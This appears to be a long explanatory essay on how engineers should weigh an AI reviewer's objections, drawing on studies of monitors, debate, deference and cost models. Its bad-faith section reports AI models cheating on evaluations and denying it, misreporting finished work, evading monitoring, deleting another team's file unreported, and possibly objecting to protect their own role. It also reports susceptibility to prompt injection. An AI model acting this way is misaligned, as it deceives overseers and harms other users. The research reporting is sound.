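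In one of the 24, a model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player adds a mute. It argued that a different quantity, the amplitude, decreases, and so answered "down". The frequency happens to fall too, so the answer was right.

Eight AI monitors checked solutions for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. Having the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. It did not help with the 24 solutions that had a right answer but flawed reasoning, where the share flagged fell by 8 points, possibly by chance. A monitor can catch a wrong answer by comparing it with the correct one, without reading the argument, but that comparison can't reveal flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

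The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. In 177 cases, a monitor working without a key had identified the step where the reasoning first went wrong. It withdrew its objection in 2 of those cases when given the true key, and in 98 when given the false one. Stronger models were also affected; Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a key and 19% with a false one.

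False keys also led monitors to report errors in sound reasoning. When the key contradicted a correct solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new objections, the monitor wrongly faulted a particular step in the argument, not just the conclusion.

The experiment tested models, not people, so it does not show that an engineer would do the same. It also provides little evidence about dangerous errors hidden behind right answers, because only 2 of the 24 mistakes undermined the argument for the answer. Most of the others were side remarks, slips that made no difference or errors that the model later corrected. It is reasonable to give weight to a key that is supposed to be reliable, but the monitor's verdict then looks like a separate check of the reasoning when it largely repeats the key.

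Still, a company can easily recreate these conditions by asking an AI to review an objection and mentioning that senior engineers have already approved the plan. This suggests to the AI which answer is expected, and it may then find fault with a good objection. It would be safer to give the AI the plan and the objection without saying which side anyone favours.

### The cost of checking

Explanations are useful mainly when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's route easier than finding one's own. Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that most explanations fail because they don't let a person verify the answer. A list of the factors an AI considered, for instance, may be accurate but give the reader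 no way to check the answer.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of the costs. Suppose an AI drafts a brief, and the draft has a serious error with probability q. If there is an error, a person who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Fixing an error costs R minutes, and missing one costs c minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above κ/(c − R). Above that point, someone who knows the AI's true error rate should keep checking until the chance of a missed error has fallen to κ/(c − R), and then stop.

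In Lijo's example, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| AI's error rate | Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 5 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1 minute | 4.1 minutes | 0.17% |

Making the AI five times more accurate saves about eight minutes of checking, but just as many errors get through, because the person checks less. Making its work five times easier to check saves about the same time and also cuts missed errors by four-fifths. The exact results depend on assuming that errors turn up at a steady rate during a search, and real reviewers won't follow the formula. But the formula explains why a company might prefer an AI whose work is easy to check over one that is slightly more accurate.

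An overseer who overestimates an AI may check too little of its work. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in briefs that another AI had drafted. When the reviewer was told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used a single model with costs written into its instructions, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in people. Overseers also need a lot of evidence before they stop checking altogether. In Lijo's example, a company would need 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile.

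A person might need ten minutes to check an objection to the migration that names the script, the line that deletes the table and the billing code that reads it. Checking a vague objection such as "The old system may have hidden dependencies" could take a week. A company can require its AI reviewer to state, with each reason, where a person should look and what they should find there.

### Critics and debates

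An engineer without time to check everything can ask a second model to criticise the first one's reasoning. How much this helps depends heavily on the model. The figures below come from the part of Yeadon and colleagues' experiment in which monitors had no answer key. The last column assumes that half of all solutions are flawed.

| Critic | Flawed solutions it flags | Sound solutions it flags | Chance that a flagged solution is flawed |
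|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 81% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 51% |

DeepSeek's model caught nearly every flawed solution, but only because it objected to nearly everything, so its criticism was almost no help in telling flawed solutions from sound ones. A company choosing a critic should therefore test it on both sound and flawed reasoning. Even when a critic correctly flags a solution, it may misidentify the error. On average, the eight monitors flagged 62% of flawed solutions and named the exact first error in only 26%. An engineer should use the critic's comments to decide where to look, and then check the step directly.

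How strict a critic should be depends on how much harm comes from accepting bad steps and from rejecting good ones. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off mathematically for programs that learn to check reasoning step by step. Accepting a bad step is often worse, the paper notes, because later steps may build on the mistake, whereas a model can usually try again after a rejection. But a checker that must never accept a bad step can end up rejecting many good ones. In some of the paper's examples, tolerating one more bad step lets the checker avoid wrongly rejecting an arbitrarily large number of good ones. These checkers judge only whether each step is valid given the steps before it, not whether the argument makes progress toward a conclusion, so a critic of this kind could approve every sentence of an objection that gives no good reason to cancel.

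Some critics use outside evidence. The tool that Chen and colleagues built divides written reasoning into steps, picks out the checkable claims and identifies which claims support which conclusions. It then searches the web for evidence about the facts and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows. When sources conflict or the tool finds none, it flags the claim and leaves the decision to the user. A web search can't reach much of what an engineer needs to check, because it is in company systems, but the same approach could work with access to the code and logs. The tool did well in interviews with 16 users, which is encouraging, but participants in the Microsoft study also liked a display that did not improve their accuracy.

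In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. They answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate between models that had read the story, compared with 60% without one. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text, so the judges did not have to rely only on how persuasive the debaters were. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after consulting a single adviser.

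Debates may also work reasonably well without a human judge. To help label their physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 look for errors, GPT-5.5 challenge its findings, and Claude reply and give a final verdict. The verdict matched the physicists' on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. In a small pilot on different solutions, pairs of human annotators had agreed 86% of the time. When the models and the physicists both named a first error, they chose the same step about half the time, so even experts may not agree on where an argument goes wrong.

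For the migration, one model could argue for going ahead and another for cancelling. This would help most if the dispute depended on something in the plan or the code, because each model could cite a line for the engineer to read. It would help much less if the decisive fact were undocumented, because neither model would have access to it, and the engineer might wrongly believe that a thorough debate had covered everything.

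### Certificates

The engineer can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a certificate, meaning evidence that someone can check without following how the AI found it. Examples include reproducible tests and machine-checked proofs. A certificate does not have to be persuasive, and it works whether or not the AI's written reasoning was faithful.

A result from November 2026 shows how a certificate can settle a disagreement between an AI and human experts. The question was how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, grows with their size. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows and n columns. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes how an OpenAI model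 proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, meaning that a method exists that achieves it and no method can do better.

Expert opinion alone would have given good reason to doubt the answer, but OpenAI had already published the faster method in October, and outside researchers had re-proved it. For the full result, the November paper stated the exponent in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A mathematician who had expected 2 could rely on the proof without deciding whether to trust the model or working out why it had succeeded where people had failed.

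A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that the statement answers the original question. For example, a proof that one family of methods cannot achieve an exponent below 9/4 could pass the checker, and the true exponent of matrix multiplication might still be 2. The reader needs to look at how the file defines the exponent, which methods it covers and whether it assumes anything without proof. This is usually much less work than following the proof. A programmer also can't decide from the theorem alone whether to change any software, because it concerns how the work grows for very large matrices, and a method with a better exponent can still be slower at practical sizes.

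An AI that objects to a migration will rarely have a formal proof, but it could often supply a test, such as a script that copies last month's data to a test machine, runs the migration and billing there, and compares the new invoices with the ones the company sent. If the discounts are missing, the engineer has seen the failure and can stop arguing about whether the AI is trustworthy. A passing test is weaker evidence, because it covers only the failures it was designed to detect.

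The engineer should read the test as carefully as a mathematician would read the theorem. The invoices it uses for comparison may be wrong, just as an answer key can be. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. The test must also measure the right thing. If it checks only whether the billing run finishes, it would pass even if every customer with a discount had been charged full price.

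## Deciding on an objection that nobody can explain

Checking an AI's reasons will not always settle a disagreement. Suppose the AI objects to the migration because some combination of the steps is likely to cause a failure, but it cannot identify which steps when the engineer asks. The engineer rereads the whole plan and finds nothing wrong. This objection is unexplained, meaning that the overseer cannot identify or confirm its grounds after a review.

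An engineer who finds nothing wrong has only weak evidence against the AI's objection, because the flaw may be of a kind that the engineer would miss even if it were there.

### What a clean review is worth

In the earlier example, the AI objected to 135 of every 1,000 plans, and 40 of those 135 had a serious flaw, or about 30%. Suppose the engineers read all 135 again, with a review sensitivity of 60%. They find 24 of the 40 flaws and miss 16. If they never report a flaw in a sound plan, the 95 sound plans all get a clean review too, meaning a review that found no flaw. That makes 111 clean reviews, 16 of them of flawed plans, so the chance of a flaw after a clean review is about 14%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the review and s is the review sensitivity, the chance afterwards is

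p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

| Review sensitivity | Flawed plans missed, out of 40 | Chance of a flaw after a clean review | Overriding is cheaper only if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 30% | 2.4 times a dropped sound plan |
| 20% | 32 | 25% | 3.0 times |
| 60% | 16 | 14% | 5.9 times |
| 80% | 8 | 8% | 11.9 times |
| 95% | 2 | 2% | 47.5 times |

If a failure is 20 times as bad as a dropped plan, the override threshold is 4.8%, and a clean review brings the chance of failure below that only if the review's sensitivity exceeds about 88%. Few engineers could show that they catch that large a share of flaws, and finding 12 of 20 planted flaws, as in the earlier example, would not be enough.

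One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the reviewer never reports a flaw in a sound plan. This assumption has little effect on the result. If the reviewer wrongly reported a flaw in 10% of sound plans, the chance that a plan is flawed after a clean review would be 16% instead of 14%.

The other assumption, which matters more, is that the engineer's chance of finding a plan's flaw does not depend on whether the AI objected. If both tend to notice the same obvious flaws, the engineer will catch more of the flaws than usual when the AI has objected, and a clean review is stronger evidence that the plan is sound than the table shows. But these plans had already passed an engineer's first reading, so few obvious flaws remain. An engineer who finds 60% of planted flaws may well find a smaller share of the flaws that remain in these plans.

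An average sensitivity can also cover two very different kinds of flaw. Suppose that 24 of the 40 flawed plans have a flaw that any careful engineer would find on a second reading, and the other 16 have one that depends on how two databases lock their records, which nobody on the team understands. The average is still 60%, and one clean review leaves the same 14% chance of a flaw, but that chance stays at 14% after a third reading or a tenth. If every reading had an independent 60% chance of finding any flaw, two clean reviews would reduce the chance to about 6%. An engineer who keeps rereading the plan may therefore become more confident without learning anything new.

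A company with good records can avoid some of these assumptions by calculating what share of the past objections that nobody could explain after a review turned out to be right. That share might be lower than 14%, because an AI that has found a real flaw can often point to it, or higher, if the AI is best at noticing things that are hard to put into words. The company would need to know what happened to the plans it dropped, which takes the sort of audit described earlier.

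### Flaws that experts did not see

Experts sometimes miss errors, even in their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The strongest AI agent tested, GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers checked these cases with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and the agent's answers all matched the corrected ones. The agent's final score was 49 out of 50, so it was right in all but one of its disagreements with the original answer key.

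The researchers rechecked these solutions because the agent had disagreed with them, so any mistake that both the agent and a specialist made could still be in the answer key. It also helped that a specialist can redo a calculation line by line once someone questions it. An engineer has less information to work with when an AI objects to a plan without saying which step is the problem.

The same agent also raised unfounded objections. In a second set of runs, without web access, it failed on three more problems and rejected two of those as impossible. It had found solutions to both when it could search the literature. An overseer who is told "this cannot work" could start by asking what the AI was unable to look up.

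In one trial, heart specialists stuck to wrong answers even after an AI had given them the right ones. Severe aortic stenosis is a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. It often produces a large pressure difference across the valve, which is easy to recognise on an ultrasound scan. In low-gradient cases, the valve is just as narrow but the pressure difference is smaller, often because the heart pumps less blood with each beat. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 scans, once with an AI's result and once without. Half the patients had severe stenosis, and the AI flagged all 100 of them. The table shows how many severe cases the cardiologists missed, calculated from the published percentages.

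| | Readings | Missed without the AI | Missed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-gradient cases | 235 | 14 | 6 |
| Low-gradient cases | 265 | 89 | 75 |
| All severe cases | 500 | 103 | 81 |

In all 81 readings in the last column, the cardiologist had the AI's correct result but did not diagnose severe stenosis. The drop from 103 to 81 could be due to chance (p = 0.073). No cardiologist followed the AI consistently. One missed many cases without the AI and did not improve when using it.

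The cardiologists' reviews caught 94% of high-gradient cases but only 66% of low-gradient ones. A cardiologist who knew only the 79% average would have put too much trust in their own negative reviews when the gradient was low, which is where the AI had most to add. The AI also used different evidence from the cardiologists. Its developers trained it without the measurements taken just below the valve, so it had to infer that the valve was narrow from changes that usually occur elsewhere in the heart.

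The AI's perfect record probably overstates its accuracy. The software applies guideline limits, such as a valve area of one square centimetre or less, and the study used similar limits to define its severe cases. In an earlier American validation, the AI detected 82% of severe cases. It also flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, so cardiologists who rejected a flag were sometimes right. The AI's maker sponsored the trial, employs one of its authors and pays consulting fees to two others. But the number of cases the cardiologists missed does not depend on the AI's record, because independent experts had settled each diagnosis before anyone ran the software.

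The cardiologists' decisions about whom to refer for further tests did improve with the AI (p = 0.016). Some cardiologists may have been unwilling to change a diagnosis based on the AI's output alone but willing to order more tests.

In the next study, many of the doctors could not explain why they disagreed with the AI either. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists looked for cancerous or precancerous tissue in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that changes the lining of the gullet. An AI marked suspicious areas on the screen. The published counts imply 220 decisions in which either the AI or the endoscopist, but not both, was right in the end. The AI was right in 165 and the endoscopist in 55. When the researchers interviewed the endoscopists about why they had disregarded the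 AI, many said only that its advice "did not feel right".

Such a feeling can be good evidence if it is usually correct, and an experienced person may notice something real before they can name it. Here, the endoscopists who went against the AI were right one time in four. Some of them may have had definite reasons, so this figure doesn't measure intuition alone. Still, accepting the AI's verdict every time would have been right in 85% of decisions, compared with the 74% the endoscopists achieved with its help.

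The steadiness of the AI's marking gave the endoscopists a clue to whether it was right. The marking stayed steady on screen in 82% of the cases where an endoscopist changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 38% of the cases where the change was for the worse. An engineer can check for similar consistency by submitting the plan several times in fresh sessions. If the AI objects in two runs out of ten, the objection probably deserves less weight than if it objects in all ten.

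### A fault that doctors recognised

The best-known case on the other side is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts how the project trained several models, one of which expressed what it had learned as readable rules. According to one rule, asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

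Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. This was because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model trained on this data to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

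The doctors in this case could explain their objection. The model lacked information about how hospitals had treated these patients, and the doctors could say which way that pushed the prediction. They could also read the model's rule. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, had learned from the same data and had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it. If a doctor had seen only its score for one patient with asthma, the score would have seemed too low, but the doctor would have had no way to show why. The team decided that the network was too risky to use.

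An AI that reviews migration plans could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it learned from the company's past migrations, and engineers wrote a detailed rollback procedure only when they expected trouble. Plans with a detailed procedure would then have failed more often than plans without one, and the AI might object to a plan because it includes one, even though the procedure makes the plan safer. An engineer who suspects this can remove the procedure from a copy of the plan and check whether the AI still objects.

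### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing both

Philosophers disagree about the general rule for such cases. According to the preemption account, a person who recognises a reliable authority should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict. Joseph Raz developed this idea for legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. According to the total-evidence view, the person should treat the verdict as a weighty reason and combine it with their own reasons. Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy have defended versions of this view. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out both accounts and asks how they apply when the authority is an AI.

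The two accounts can lead to different decisions about the migration. Suppose a failure is 4 times as bad as a dropped plan, so an engineer should override the objection only if the chance of a flaw is below 20%. An engineer who disregards the clean review still puts that chance at 30% and follows the objection. An engineer who counts the review, which has a sensitivity of 60%, lowers the chance to 14% and overrides it. If a failure is 20 times as bad, both follow the objection.

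The main argument for preemption is about track records. In the earlier example, an AI with 90% accuracy and an engineer with 80% disagree on 26 questions in every 100, and the AI is right on 18 of those. An engineer who always follows the AI gets 90 of the 100 questions right. One who keeps their own answer in half of the disagreements, with no skill at choosing which half, gets 85. Giving some weight to one's own opinion here loses five right answers in every hundred, and the endoscopists lost accuracy in much the same way.

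The argument assumes that the engineer has no skill at choosing. Someone who combined all the evidence correctly would do at least as well, on average, as someone who copied the AI, so the total-evidence view is right in principle. The case for preemption is that people often combine evidence badly, as the radiologists did.

Lange argues that AI makes each of three standard objections to preemption more serious. The simplest is that an authority can lack a fact that the other person has. People may assume that an opaque AI that is usually right has already taken their fact into account.

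A defender of preemption can allow for some mistakes. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see the mistake without redoing the sum. A total that is off by thousands may look normal. Raz argued that an authority could still do its job if people were free to disregard its clear mistakes, since they could spot them without repeating its reasoning. An engineer could use this exception if the AI had reviewed last month's draft instead of the current one. The exception doesn't help with an unexplained objection, which contains nothing specific enough to be clearly mistaken.

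Lackey objects that people who have learned to trust a bad authority would have no reasons left that could show them it is bad. Lange adds that AI systems can shape what their users read, and that they show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert lacks the relevant knowledge. This second point fits image classifiers better than language models, which can express doubt in words, though those words may not reflect the model's actual uncertainty. A defender of deference could also reply that someone other than the engineer can check the authority. If the company audits the AI's objections every quarter, the engineer can defer on Friday evening without anyone having to trust the AI blindly.

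Jäger, Dormandy and others object that a person who replaces their own reasons with a bare verdict loses the basis for their belief and gets nothing in return. An engineer who cancels because of an unexplained objection does not know how to repair the plan or recognise the same flaw in the next one. This is a real loss, but it mostly affects later decisions. Friday's decision should depend on whether the plan is likely to fail. Preemption limits only what counts towards that decision, so the engineer can still record their own view and keep looking for the flaw on Monday.

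### Four conditions for withholding deference

Lange's own proposal is a version of the total-evidence view. Users should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has a validated record
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it
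- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

When none of the conditions holds, users should defer, and their own reasons do not affect the outcome. This makes the rule closer to preemption than its name suggests. The rule also covers only when to defer, not when to override. An engineer who stops deferring still has to estimate the chance of a flaw, and that chance may be well above the threshold.

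If the company tested its AI only on ordinary code changes and never on a full migration, the 80% detection rate and the 10% false-alarm rate may be wrong for this plan, and so may the 30%. But every plan differs from the test cases in some way, so an engineer who wants to dismiss an objection can always find a mismatch. It is fairer to ask whether the engineer would have accepted the AI's approval of the same plan. If so, the plan was close enough to the test cases for the AI's objection to count too.

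**Recurring errors.** A pattern of errors that covers this particular objection would meet this condition. If the AI had objected to every plan that used a certain backup tool and had been wrong each time, another objection to such a plan would mean very little. Five false alarms in a row are not enough, because the 30% already allows for false alarms, and at that rate any five objections have about a 17% chance of all being wrong.

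The engineer's own opinion counts as a conflicting authority only if the engineer is about as reliable as the AI. Suppose a second AI with the same error rates reviews the plan and approves it. Even if its errors are independent of the first AI's, the chance of a flaw falls only from 30% to about 9%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold. If both AIs learned from similar data, it falls by less. A conflict between two good authorities is a reason to stop deferring to either, but it does not justify running the plan when running a flawed plan would do far more harm than holding back a sound one.

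Overseers will most often appeal to **evidence that the AI did not consider**, because nearly everyone knows something the AI does not. The cardiologists could have done so for every scan, since they saw the moving images of the heart and the AI used only the measurements. They still missed severe cases that it had flagged. Evidence that the AI lacks is helpful only if it would look different depending on whether the AI is right.

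To bring the chance of a flaw from 30% to below 4.8%, the engineer needs evidence that is at least 8.4 times as likely to turn up when the plan is sound as when it is flawed. If a review that would catch a flaw 60% of the time finds nothing, the remaining evidence needs to be only 3.4 times as likely.

Suppose the engineer used the same plan two months ago to migrate a small subsidiary, and it worked. The AI has no record of this. If a sound plan would succeed in such a trial 95% of the time and a seriously flawed one 25% of the time, the success is 3.8 times as likely with a sound plan. The trial and the clean review together reduce the chance of a serious flaw to about 4.2%, just low enough to justify an override. The trial alone would not be enough, since it leaves a 10% chance. The 4.2% figure also assumes that the review and the trial are independent evidence, but both could easily miss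 a flaw that appears only with millions of records.

The backup that the engineer made on Friday morning would answer an objection about missing backups, but it doesn't make an unexplained objection less likely to be right. It may still make a failure less harmful. If the company could restore its records quickly, so that a failure was only 5 times as bad as a dropped plan, the threshold would rise to 17% and the engineer could override at 14%. Private information about how bad each outcome would be is often the most useful kind in these disputes, because the engineer can use it without working out why the AI objected.

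The condition includes the word "plausibly" because the engineer can rarely be sure what the AI considered. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing reason and asking for a new assessment. If the AI withdraws its objection, that reason was probably relevant, although a model may also withdraw an objection because the user seems to want it to. Asking in a new session, without hinting at the preferred answer, reduces that risk.

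### Objections made in bad faith

An unexplained objection may have little to do with the plan. The AI could be pursuing an aim of its own, as in the earlier case where the new system would bring in a different AI reviewer. If its training penalised missed flaws heavily and false alarms hardly at all, it might object to any long plan without working through it. Or someone may have hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection) in a document that the AI read, such as a supplier's manual.

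The AI's motives would matter little if the engineer could confirm its reasons, but the engineer can judge an unexplained objection only by considering the AI that raised it.

If the objection carries no information, the chance of a flaw returns to the 5% that applied before the AI said anything, and a clean review with a sensitivity of 60% lowers it to about 2%, below the threshold. But if the objection might instead be as informative as the AI's usual ones, overriding is the better choice only when the engineer is at least 78% confident, after the review, that it is uninformative. Knowing that the AI has a motive to object will seldom justify that much confidence, because an AI that the new system would replace may still be right that the migration will fail.

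Overseers can learn little by asking the AI about its motives, because it may not answer honestly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

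Serious misconduct seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. An AI reviewer that makes unfinished work look finished in this way would be more likely to approve a plan it had not read properly than to object to one, so its approvals may deserve more suspicion than its objections. That depends on what its training rewarded, which the engineer usually cannot find out.

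Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

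| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Models from the same developer can differ as much as models from different developers. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. An engineer therefore has little use for a general opinion about whether AI, or even one developer's AI, is trustworthy. The engineer's company needs to know which model reviewed the plan, and it should treat an updated model as a new reviewer with no established record. Small differences in the table mean less because the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence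 interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

These rates do not measure how often a model objects in bad faith. Gray Swan gave the agents tasks to complete, and deleting a file to finish a task is different from advising a person against a plan. The rates also do not measure accuracy, since a model that never cheated could still raise 95 honest false alarms for every 40 flaws it found.

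How often a model cheats can also depend on how clearly the instructions define what is allowed. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that it was being tested on its own ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what a player can work out for itself, the model used the program in none of 5 games. Similarly, a company that tells its AI reviewer to "check this plan" may get objections based on a quick skim. It could instead require the AI to read every file and list any it did not open, and the engineer could compare that list with the log of files it opened.

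A low cheating rate does not protect against hidden instructions either. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection. If the plan includes documents from outside the company, an engineer who suspects interference should also check the AI's results on prompt injection and test whether it still objects when those documents are removed.

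## Delaying, testing, escalating and setting rules in advance

An engineer who cannot find the flaw or show that the AI is acting in bad faith has options besides running the migration or dropping it. The company could rehearse the plan on a copy of the data, move a few customers first, prepare a way to reverse the migration, or bring in someone else. Each of these takes time or money, so it is worth doing only if it can change the decision or limit the damage.

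### What cardiologists say they would do

In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 consultant cardiologists in Britain what they would do if an AI contradicted their reading of a heart scan. In one scenario, only the cardiologist had diagnosed coronary artery disease, and in the other, only the AI had. In both scenarios, the most common answer was to order more tests. Many would also ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records, and only a few would do nothing further.

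On average, the cardiologists would want to be 69% sure of their own diagnosis to do nothing further in the first scenario, and 65% sure in the second. These figures are oddly close, since wrongly dismissing the AI leads to unneeded treatment in the first scenario and a missed disease in the second. Someone who weighed those harms would probably want a different level of confidence for each. Cardiologists who trusted AI more also wanted to be surer before disregarding it, by about eight percentage points for each step on a five-point scale, but this link was clear only in the first scenario.

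The survey recorded a convenience sample's intentions about AI tools in general. Still, the answers fit the aortic stenosis trial, in which cardiologists' referrals for further tests improved with the AI but their diagnoses did not clearly improve.

Testing after every disagreement would be expensive. Mahdavi and colleagues also analysed 854 patients from a trial of one AI system. The system contradicted the clinician in 113 cases and rejected another 222 scans as too poor to read. They estimate that a rise of one percentage point in false positives across the 61,000 such scans Britain does each year would lead to about 610 unnecessary investigations, costing £1.4 million.

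### What a test is worth

After a clean review, the migration plan still has a 14% chance of a serious flaw, so the average loss is 2.88 units if the engineer goes ahead and 0.86 if the engineer drops the plan. Suppose a rehearsal adds a loss of 0.2 units, catches 90% of the remaining flaws and never fails a sound plan. The engineer will go ahead if the plan passes and drop it if it fails. The only other loss comes from flawed plans that pass. It averages 0.29 units, which brings the total to 0.49.

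Before its own cost, the rehearsal reduces the expected loss from 0.86 to 0.29, a saving of 0.57. If it costs more than that, the company should simply drop the plan. If a lost weekend costs £10,000, for example, the rehearsal is worth up to about £5,700. In general, when dropping the plan is cheaper than going ahead untested, the highest price worth paying for a test without false alarms is

(1 − p) − Lp(1 − s)

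where p is the chance of a flaw, L is the cost of a failure in units of a dropped sound plan, and s is the share of flaws the test catches. If the answer is negative, the test is worth nothing.

| Share of remaining flaws the test catches | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.3% | nothing |
| 80% | 3.3% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 1.7% | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.86 |

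A test that catches fewer than about 70% of flaws is worthless for this decision, because even a pass would leave the risk above the 4.8% threshold, and the engineer would drop the plan whatever the result. It could still help with a later decision, since the team may learn from a failed rehearsal what to repair. False alarms also lower a test's value. If the test that catches 90% of flaws also failed one sound plan in ten, its value would fall from 0.57 to 0.48.

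The 90% has to apply to the flaws the engineers missed. A rehearsal with a thousand records would not reveal flaws that appear only at full scale.

A rehearsal also takes time. If it runs until Monday, the company loses the weekend anyway and can use the result only for its next attempt. Holding the plan for a week without testing it or learning anything new is worse, because the engineer will face the same 14% next Friday.

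Delay can do more harm than the flaw a test is meant to catch. Suppose again that the old disks are failing, so that dropping a sound plan means a loss of 10 units instead of 1. The engineer should then go ahead even without a test, at an average loss of 2.88. The 90% rehearsal would reduce that by 2.59. But if the disks have a 10% chance of failing on any given day, and losing them would be as bad as a failed migration, each day of waiting adds an average loss of about 2 units. A one-day rehearsal is then worth running if it adds less than about 0.6 units of loss beyond the delay, and a two-day rehearsal is not worth running even if it adds none.

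### Staging the plan or making it reversible

The company could move 5% of its customers first. Suppose that a failure at this stage would harm only those customers and cause a loss of 1 unit, and that 90% of flaws would show up. The expected loss is then 0.42 units, slightly less than with the rehearsal. But the company would have to run two systems side by side, and if that cost more than 0.07 units, the rehearsal would be cheaper.

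Giving a new system to a small group of customers first can expose flaws that a test would miss, because real customers do things that testers don't anticipate. But those flaws are found by harming some of these customers, and the company has to decide who goes first. A small first stage may also miss a flaw that appears only when every customer is on the new system.

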